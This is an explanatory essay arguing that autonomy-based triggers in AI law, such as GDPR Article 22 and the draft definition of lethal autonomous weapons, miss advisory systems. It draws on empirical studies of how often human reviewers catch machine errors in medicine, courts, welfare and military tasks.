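# Why autonomy-based definitions are weak triggers for regulating AI systems

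## What a rule keyed to autonomy measures

Many laws and proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a system only if it acts without human intervention, or apply more strictly the less a human intervenes. European data protection law restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Diplomats at weapons talks argue about machines that select and attack targets on their own, and vehicle regulators sort driving systems by how much of the driving the machine does. In this debate, *autonomy* means the degree to which a system carries out a task without human intervention. A *trigger* is the condition that decides whether a legal rule applies to a system, or which tier of duties applies. An *autonomy trigger* is a trigger that depends on the system's autonomy.

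Critics of autonomy triggers object mainly that they miss systems that only advise. A *decision-support system* gives a person information, scores or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to that person. For example, software may label a benefits claim "likely fraud" but leave it to an officer to stop the payment. If the officer does so nearly every time the label appears, the software largely decides who gets paid, yet a rule about machines that act alone, read literally, doesn't cover it. Critics favour two other tests. An *influence trigger* depends on how much a system's output shapes a decision, whoever formally makes it. An *effect trigger* depends on how the decision or action affects people, such as whether they lose work, benefits, liberty or their lives.

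### What a trigger does

A regulation must specify what it covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when it takes effect. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) focuses on what a regulation covers and lists requirements for any legal definition that sets this scope. The definition should not be *over-inclusive* (covering cases outside the rule's purpose) or *under-inclusive* (missing cases within it). It should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people usually have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Some of these requirements come from constitutional principles. European Union law forbids measures that go further than their objective requires, and United States courts can strike down a statute so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning.

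Most regulatory triggers use a proxy for the danger, something easier to observe that tends to go along with it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept this in principle, since the law uses proxies all the time, but they are concerned about proxies that diverge from what they stand for. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would almost certainly have left out OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year that outperformed many of the leading models at coding and mathematics. Meanwhile, falling computing costs would have brought more and more ordinary models over the threshold, which is why the bill's drafters later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers near such a threshold also have an incentive to stay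 just below it.

The absence of a human, too, is a proxy for the chance that a machine's mistake will go uncorrected and hurt someone. An autonomy trigger works well to the extent that the two are correlated.

Some statutes use autonomy to help define what they cover. The United States defence authorisation act for 2019 defines AI to include, among several alternatives, any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Other laws use autonomy as a threshold for duties or prohibitions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so its trigger depends on both autonomy and effect.

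The remaining job is to divide responsibility between a machine's user and its maker. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified them for most of the remaining time, and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver, who had been looking down, faced all the criminal liability, although Uber had failed to act on safety flaws. The blame went to the driver because it was their job to intervene. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone".

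### The four stages of automation

A system can act without a human in some parts of a task and not in others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so no single level describes the whole system. They care where automation enters because it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

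A system for benefit claims gathers an applicant's records from employers and tax offices and analyzes them to produce a fraud score. It may also recommend refusing the claim, and it may stop the payment itself. Most autonomy triggers depend only on the last one or two of these stages, because they test whether the machine made the decision and whether the decision took effect without anyone's approval. Schuett describes one such trigger, the ability to make automated decisions, and notes that it leaves out systems that only make suggestions while humans make the final decision.

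Advisory software influences a decision before the officer makes it. By gathering and analysing records, it determines which files reach the officer, in what order and under what label. An officer reviewing a recommended refusal can compare it with the evidence on the screen, but the same software selected that evidence, so the officer may be unable to see an error made while gathering records. A claim that the software wrongly marks as clean may never be reviewed. The final decision can therefore be fully human even though nearly everything that determines it is automated.

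Conversely, a system can be highly autonomous in carrying out decisions without influencing any of them. For example, a program might print and post ten thousand letters overnight, each giving a decision that an official has already made.

### What autonomy leaves out

Autonomy is easily confused with capability (what a system can do), influence (how far its output shapes a decision) and severity (how bad the result is when something goes wrong). All four can vary separately. A thermostat runs a building's heating for years without anyone's approval but can do almost nothing else. A leading language model that only answers a chemist's questions is very capable but, in that use, has hardly any autonomy. *AI agents*, systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on other systems, tend to have a good deal of both capability and autonomy, which may be one reason people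 confuse the two.

The severity of harm does not follow from a system's capability either. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes how British regulators used an algorithm in 2020 to derive pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistics, yet its biased results and the public anger that followed led senior civil servants to resign. Severity does not follow from autonomy either. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. Both can act unprompted, but only the second seems to call for consumer protection.

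Systems used in high-stakes decisions may even be less autonomous than others, because institutions are often most reluctant to remove the human where the stakes are highest. A judge still passes sentence, and a doctor still signs the treatment plan. A trigger that requires the absence of a human will therefore tend to leave out the software used in some of the gravest decisions.

### Gates, switches and trivial monitoring

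Recent work tries to replace loose talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop with causal definitions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base theirs on what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process could then produce no decision, the person is "in the loop" and works like a gate, because the system's output takes effect only after somebody acts. If the process would finish anyway but the person can prevent or change the result, the person is "on the loop" and works like a switch.

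The older scales of automation do not single out this difference. On one widely used ten-level scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it acts. This is one small step on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because if the human does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

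Whether a gate is safer than a switch depends on the person. Someone who must approve every case but clicks "approve" without looking is a gate in the full causal sense, yet provides no oversight. A supervisor with time, training and authority who watches a process that runs by default may stop far more errors. Baum and Laux therefore suggest that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, may protect people better than the wording of GDPR Article 22, which a perfunctory gate can satisfy.

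Another question is whether the person using a system can still form a judgment without it. A judge who weighs a risk score against their own reading of the case could have formed a view without the score. A clinician who developed their sense of danger while relying on a predictive model may be unable to do so, and will find it harder to notice when the model is wrong.

Chiodo and colleagues reach a related classification through computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can compute. They treat the software as a procedure T and the person as an outside source of answers, f, that T can consult; the two together compute a result written T^f. What matters is how many "real queries" T makes. A query is real if the person's answer can send the computation down different paths and those paths can end in different results. The power to halt everything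 does not count. Three arrangements follow:

- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. T computes the same result whoever the person is, and the person can only let it through or stop it. A route planner that offers one route, to take or leave, works this way.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer to it is the output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
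- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance. The planner asks when the driver has to arrive and who else is coming, and may end up suggesting the train.

The two classifications can disagree about an official who may only approve or block a penalty that software has proposed. Under Baum and Laux's classification, the official is a gate, because no penalty is issued without the official's approval. Under that of Chiodo and colleagues, this is trivial monitoring, because the official can stop the result but not shape it. Both classifications describe what a person can do, but neither measures how often the person does it, which matters a great deal to the people affected.

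### An illustrative calculation

A small formula makes the point concrete. Suppose that

Harm = N × e × (1 − c) × s

where N is the number of decisions, e is the system's error rate, s is the average severity of a wrong decision, and c is the *error-catching rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that the people reviewing them correct before harm follows. Under full automation nobody reviews anything and c is zero.

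In a hypothetical example, an agency handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its software makes a wrong recommendation in 5% of them, or 5,000 cases. All 5,000 errors stand under full automation, 4,500 stand if reviewers catch 10% of them, and 1,000 stand if reviewers catch 80%. A second agency buys better software, which is wrong in only 1% of cases, and lets it decide alone.

| Arrangement | Error rate | Errors caught | Wrong decisions that stand | Within an autonomy trigger? |
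|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 5% | none | 5,000 | Yes |
| Weak review | 5% | 10% | 4,500 | No |
| Strong review | 5% | 80% | 1,000 | No |
| Full automation, better software | 1% | none | 1,000 | Yes |

The legal line separates full automation from weak review, which differ by 500 wrong decisions, but puts weak and strong review on the same side, although they differ by 3,500. It also separates strong review from the better software, although both wrongly treat the same number of people. If the rule is meant to reduce wrongful refusals, it is under-inclusive because it leaves out the agency with weak review, and arguably over-inclusive because it covers the agency with the accurate machine.

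Everything here depends on c, which is hard to determine from a system's design. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence supports, lowers c by an amount that depends on the task and the workplace. False alarms can also lower it. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms through AI-powered scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The stadium had a meaningful human check on paper, because staff were meant to check by hand anyone the scanners flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that those staff may have been tired from checking large crowds and may have lost faith in a machine that was so often wrong.

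The formula leaves out a good deal, most importantly that reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. In the example, 95,000 of the 100,000 recommendations are right. If reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of those, they add 1,900 errors. Weak review then produces 6,400 wrong decisions, more than the 5,000 under full automation, and strong review produces 2,900. Reviewers who catch only a tenth of the software's mistakes increase the total number of errors if they reverse more than about one in 190 correct recommendations.

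Human checks can also cause delays. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, its detection system, which was not an AI, correctly raised the alarm. French practice did not allow such alarms to call the fire brigade automatically, so an employee on his third day had to send a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the wrong attic. Chiodo and colleagues estimate that more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight in a way that counts the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those of the AI. They also expect good oversight to reduce the severity of harms as well as their number, whereas the formula holds severity, s, fixed.

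The formula makes other simplifications that matter less for the comparison but could matter in a real case. Reviewers may catch obvious errors but miss serious ones. Automation may increase N by making decisions easier to make. The formula also leaves out who is accountable for a mistake and how errors affect different groups of people.

### Why legislators use autonomy triggers anyway

Autonomy triggers are popular because they seem to draw a clear line between systems that need somebody's approval before they act and systems that do not. Schuett rates definitions of this type as precise, understandable and practicable. Broader tests have a poor record on those points. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017. O'Shaughnessy reports that it spent much of its eighteen-month term trying to agree on what such a system was, after a city agency objected that the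 proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, defined "decision" to include anything with a material effect on a person's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might then have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Autonomy triggers are also easy to check. An inspector can find an approval step in a system's design before the system runs. To measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, the inspector has to watch real reviewers at work and know the right answer in each case.

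Stricter rules for systems whose errors no person can stop do address a real danger. For these systems, c is zero by definition, and errors can accumulate as fast as the machine acts. An emergency braking system, for example, acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, so any protection must come from its settings and testing. Accountability offers another argument for such rules. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) observes that a human in the loop would bear the consequences of mistakes and therefore has an incentive to avoid them. The Uber case weakens this argument, because an incentive helps little when the warning comes a fifth of a second before impact.

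The line is less clear than it seems, because whether a human is in the loop depends on which process one examines. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless overruled, and brakes in an emergency without asking, so the answer differs for each function. Chiodo and colleagues add that it is fairly easy to show that a human is present and much harder to show how much the human will do; a system could ask its operator questions and ignore the answers. Because a human's presence is easy to check, the trigger is also easy to avoid, as with California's computing threshold. A firm that wants to escape a rule on fully automated decisions can add an approval button, and the trigger does not require it to give the person who presses it enough time to read the file.

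Schuett grants that capability-based definitions are precise but judges them both over-inclusive and under-inclusive when used alone, and recommends combining several elements in one scope rule. GDPR Article 22 combines two, since it covers only decisions that are solely automated and have a significant effect. This excludes trivial systems such as the thermostat. On a literal reading, it also excludes advisory systems, however serious their effect, and so offers less to the person whose claim an officer refused on a machine's advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union has not always read the article so literally. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, Chiodo and colleagues report, it found a solely automated decision where a lender had relied heavily on a credit score from an outside agency.

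## How people decide when a machine advises them

The criticism of autonomy triggers depends on the empirical claim that people who are free to reject a machine's advice often follow it even when it is wrong. If reviewers caught nearly every error, a rule that covered only unreviewed systems would leave out little that mattered. Researchers have tested the claim in hospitals, courts, welfare offices and simulated military tasks, and their results differ widely.

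Many published figures do not measure how often people catch a machine's errors. An override rate is the share of all recommendations that people reject, so it counts correct and mistaken rejections together. Other studies compare decisions made with and without advice, which shows how much the advice influences people but not how many of its errors they catch.

### Physicians advised by language models

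*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer to each question and the guideline and textbook passages the model cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

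In 48 of the 736 decisions, a physician who had first answered correctly alone then received wrong advice. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases, or 64.6%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one passage supported it. The samples are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so it is uncertain how much the physicians' view of the citations affected their decisions.

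The 48 cases exclude physicians who were wrong to begin with. The study's counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 decisions and that the physician still finished with the right answer in 31 of them, or about 34%. None of the physicians who started out wrong found the right answer when the model was also wrong. Physicians also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which the model was right. That makes 128 wrong answers, compared with 215 when the physicians worked alone and 92 if they had always accepted the model's answer. On this test, the advice greatly reduced the physicians' errors, but their review of it added more errors than it removed. However, the physicians could not consult books or colleagues and had no patient in front of them.

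Other trials point to the opposite problem, too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without access. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but physicians working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

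*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But a physician could still accept an occasional wrong suggestion without leaving a detectable pattern in the notes.

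### Earlier evidence of deference

Concern about automation bias is much older than language models. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias: a systematic review*, examined 74 studies, many of them on medical software. Pooling the comparable results, they found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% relative to no advice. How often people avoid the machine's errors also depends on how often they err unaided. For example, if people are wrong in 30% of cases without advice, they would be wrong in about 38% with wrong advice and would avoid the machine's error in the other 62%.

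In later experiments on medical images, people deferred to the machine much more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. All three groups scored around 80% when the suggestion was right. The system was simulated, and few hospitals would keep using a tool that was wrong that often.

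People defer less to machines in some other medical tasks. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians caught about three-quarters of a computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, though a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs.

The best-known example from public administration is Poland's profiling of unemployed people, which began in 2014. Software assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Employment clerks could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. If 10% were, clerks corrected at most a tenth of the errors, but if only 1% were, they could have corrected almost all of them. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after a ruling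 by its Constitutional Tribunal.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied national-security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated share was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Their measure counts every change, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows how much the advice influenced people, not how well they caught errors.

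The follow-up study *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked at wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, after statistical adjustment, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets therefore caught at most about 92% of the AI's errors and the public at most about 82%, because some people who did not switch may have been wrong from the start.

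Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%, which is close to guessing. However, practice scores did not predict deference in the study's statistical model. Kahn and colleagues also classify about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. This is weak evidence of distrust, because that share probably includes people who had agreed with the advice all along. The number of trials is roughly what the design would produce if nobody were excluded.

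### Courts and child protection

Some field studies found much less deference. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a score that predicts whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Staff gave the judge the score and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, the judge released people on a signature, without bail money, in about 75% of cases both without the score (705 of 943) and with it (705 of 948).

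The average may hide changes in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. The trial involved a single judge, and the score used only age and criminal history, so it may have added little to what the judge already knew. The trial shows that a formal recommendation in a serious matter can have almost no overall influence. It doesn't show how often the judge caught wrong recommendations, because nobody can tell from a person's later conduct whether a recommendation to release or detain them was right.

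A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test. Call screeners there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

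The software flagged the riskiest cases for "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that the fault had flagged wrongly, so they were only somewhat good at telling wrong flags from correct ones. They did much better with cases that the software had scored too low. Among cases that deserved a flag, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the corrected score as the standard, although it can also misjudge a family.

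Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance, from an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the person in two samples of 605 and 904 people and a third of 1,345 civil servants. This is evidence against a special trust in machines but not against deference to them, and a benefit claimant is no better off because the officer would have followed a human adviser just as readily.

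In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. If this happens in practice, reviewers will catch fewer of the errors that harm such groups, and the average rate at which they catch errors will hide the difference. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert because of a recent Dutch scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm had helped select families for childcare-benefit investigations.

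Advice can also have a large effect even when people do not follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial on 4,681 child-protection reports in an American county. For some families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could look up a score for the risk that a child would later enter foster care. They looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, yet the teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score saved them effort in searching family history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone. A regulator who measured influence by how often staff followed the score would have missed most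 of this effect.

The following table gives a rough error-catching rate for the studies that allow one.

| People and task | Machine errors caught | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Physicians answering dermatology questions | 34% | Chanda and colleagues |
| Screeners facing wrong high-risk flags | 43% | De-Arteaga and colleagues |
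| Clinicians reading electrocardiograms | about 75% | *Black Box Warning* |
| Young adults identifying aircraft | at most 82% | Kahn and colleagues |
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | at most 92% | Kahn and colleagues |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the spread matters. Of the 5,000 wrong recommendations in the earlier benefits example, about 4,000 would go uncorrected at the bottom of this range and about 400 at the top.

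### What moves the rate

In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied too much on automated advice more often when they were under time pressure or the task was complex. This is why the minutes or seconds allowed for reviewing a military target are so contested. Lyell and Coiera's (2017) review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found over-reliance even among people doing a single task, mostly diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. They attribute it to mental load in general rather than to doing several tasks at once. More time does not always help, though. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who opened the information that would have exposed an error and made the error anyway.

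Access to independent evidence may explain much of the Allegheny result. The screeners heard the original call and could open the county's records, which were often correct when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff hired later would do as well. Baum and Laux have a similar worry about clinicians who train with a predictive model from the start.

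Better software can make people worse at catching its errors, because they stop looking for them. It can still reduce the number of errors that go uncaught. If an agency with 100,000 cases cuts its software's error rate from 5% to 2%, and the share of errors people catch falls from 60% to 20% as a result, the number of uncaught errors still drops from 2,000 to 1,600. But the people affected by the remaining errors have a harder time getting anyone to notice the mistake.

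Fear of blame can make people either less or more likely to defer to a machine. Laboratory studies have found less automation bias when people expect to answer for their decisions. In a real office, however, the effect depends on which decision they have to answer for. Polish clerks told researchers that they feared repercussions from their supervisors if they changed a profile, and that they lacked time to consider it. An official who follows the software and turns out to be wrong can blame the software, while one who overrides it has to defend a personal judgment. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the software, which should have discouraged overrides in the same way, but they still dropped a third of the flagged cases.

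The evidence that explaining a recommendation keeps people from following bad advice is poor. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues tested citations, which can look like proof without settling the question, even when the cited passage is about the right disease. When the model was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they saw support for it and 34% if they did not. But the same sign of support also led physicians to give up right answers when the model was wrong.

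Skill usually helps, as with the radiologists, but skilled people can also benefit less from advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains. The people who benefit most from advice may be the least able to recognise when it is bad. It is less clear that training in automation bias helps. The results from West Point are encouraging, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that earlier attempts to reduce the bias had little success, including training, prompts to verify and deliberate exposure to the automation's failures.

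### Oversight as a legal safeguard

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Drawing on evidence about how people use algorithmic advice, Green argues that they mostly cannot, and that requiring oversight then does harm of its own. An agency can defend a flawed or contested algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who chose and built the system.

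Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision at all and that research supports the form of human oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Human review would no longer count as a safeguard until there was evidence that it worked.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a system combining a person and an algorithm has failures of its own, such as inattention and confused handovers. Lawmakers overlook these when they add a person to supply the judgment or compassion an algorithm lacks and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. The paper calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering formula that lists what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". It argues that the law should regulate the whole system, including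 the person's workload, training and screen, much as safety regulators do for railways and nuclear plants.

They also list nine roles a human may have, of which catching errors is only one. Others include keeping a service running when the software breaks down, explaining a decision to someone it affects, slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast, and ensuring that a human has considered the case. This partly answers Green. A judge who doesn't make a sentence more accurate may still be worth having, because the defendant is entitled to be heard by a person. But a legislature that wants a human for this reason should say so, and not assume that the same person will also catch mistakes.

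The child-protection studies are a more direct reply. Professionals there resisted faulty scores and used sound ones with good judgment, which shows that Green's pessimism does not hold everywhere. But the studies do little to weaken the demand for evidence, because those workers' legal status did not distinguish them from the Polish clerks. In both countries, software advised and a human had the final say.

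That demand is harder to meet for some decisions than for others. An agency can slip test cases with known answers into a radiologist's or fraud officer's work and count how many of the software's mistakes they catch. Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations report separately on cases in which the system is wrong. For predictions, such as whether a defendant would commit a crime if released, there may be no known answer to test against. Influence is easier to measure because it only requires comparing similar cases with and without the advice. Staff in Dane County did this by giving the judge the score only in even-numbered cases.

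## Autonomous weapons and targeting-support systems

International weapons talks use a trigger based almost entirely on autonomy. For more than ten years, states have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss machines that choose and attack targets by themselves. The talks leave out software that advises an officer whom or what to attack. Armed forces already use such software, and some of the most serious allegations about military AI concern it.

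### Identify, select and engage

The treaty's members gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention ..." in those tasks.

The draft does not define "identify", "select" or "engage". Roughly, a weapon *identifies* a target when it recognises that something its sensors have detected fits a description, such as the outline of a certain type of tank. It *selects* the target when it chooses that tank for attack over other candidates, and it *engages* the target when it applies force. Because the draft joins the verbs with "and", a weapon must do all three without intervention to qualify. A drone that finds and ranks vehicles but waits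 for permission to fire does not qualify, because it does not engage them by itself, and neither does a missile that steers itself towards a truck chosen by a pilot, because it does not select the target.

Lawyers disagree most about selection. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no authoritative account of it exists. People generally assume that operators will give an autonomous weapon a target profile and that it will search an area for matches, rather than invent its own targets. If "selecting" includes the operators' choice of a category, selection is always partly human, and a state could argue that no weapon selects targets without human intervention. If it means only finding a particular object in that category, such as a tank, the machine does it alone, but the definition then leaves out a large human contribution. Sari would focus less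 on how definitions join their verbs and more on how operator and system divide the work.

Adding "identify" to the definition, which in an earlier version had only "select and engage", made this problem worse. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, some delegations feared that a third verb would narrow the definition, so the chair added a new clause when restoring "identify". A state might otherwise say that its weapon identified nothing, since soldiers had already told it what to look for. Under the new clause, labelled A, a weapon still counts even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without the clause, the definition might have covered very little, because operators would set parameters for almost every weapon of this kind.

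US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Sari quotes, defines autonomous weapons by their capability and semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

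The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, also uses "select and engage", but explains why the combination is dangerous. Once activated, the weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a general profile, so the user cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where (ICRC, 2026). Autonomy serves as a proxy for this danger in these talks, but advisory software usually poses a different one. For example, an officer who approves a strike on a building knows which building it is, but may be wrong about who is inside.

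### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition in paragraph 25 covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by "a human being operating the system".

Because the definition uses the word "capable," it depends on what a weapon can do, although some delegations wanted it to depend on what the weapon was designed to do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the group had considered such proposals and not adopted them, and that only a system's capability matters. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the definition by declaring that it expects a human to approve each shot if the weapon can also fire without approval.

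Another change may have wider effects. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the new wording, "operating together", is looser. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari explains the old phrase with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, software elsewhere may check it, and the closest launcher may fire. Sari argues that parts of such a network might now fall within the definition merely because they could contribute to an attack, and that states might have to review their legality as they do for weapons. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

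If Sari is right, the definition could cover some targeting software, but only as a component of a network that can attack without a human. It would not cover the same software if the results went to an officer who gives the order.

The clause on parameters still includes weapons whose operators have described a set of possible targets, but a second sentence now excludes attacks on a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. The chair's example was a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The exclusion would not cover a category such as "enemy tanks", within which the weapon finds its own targets.

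In the 31 August debate of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called the sentence a loophole. An operator may choose a convoy correctly, but the longer and farther a weapon travels before it strikes, the less that choice reflects what is there when it arrives. Bangladesh preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", which would have required a human to pick every member of the group. The chair had deliberately avoided that wording. As adopted, the exclusion seems to allow a weapon to decide which vehicles in a chosen formation to hit.

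Supporters of a treaty were willing to accept the definition but wanted stronger rules. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July version "workable and principled". It objected that the text did not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, and that the chair had removed a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target but stop being one before the weapon arrives, which is much less likely with a tank. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

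The December draft also required states to reduce automation bias as far as possible. Because the definition determines the scope of the whole text, this duty applied only to weapons that can attack without a human. The draft did not cover officers who approve targets proposed by software, though they are at least as exposed to the bias.

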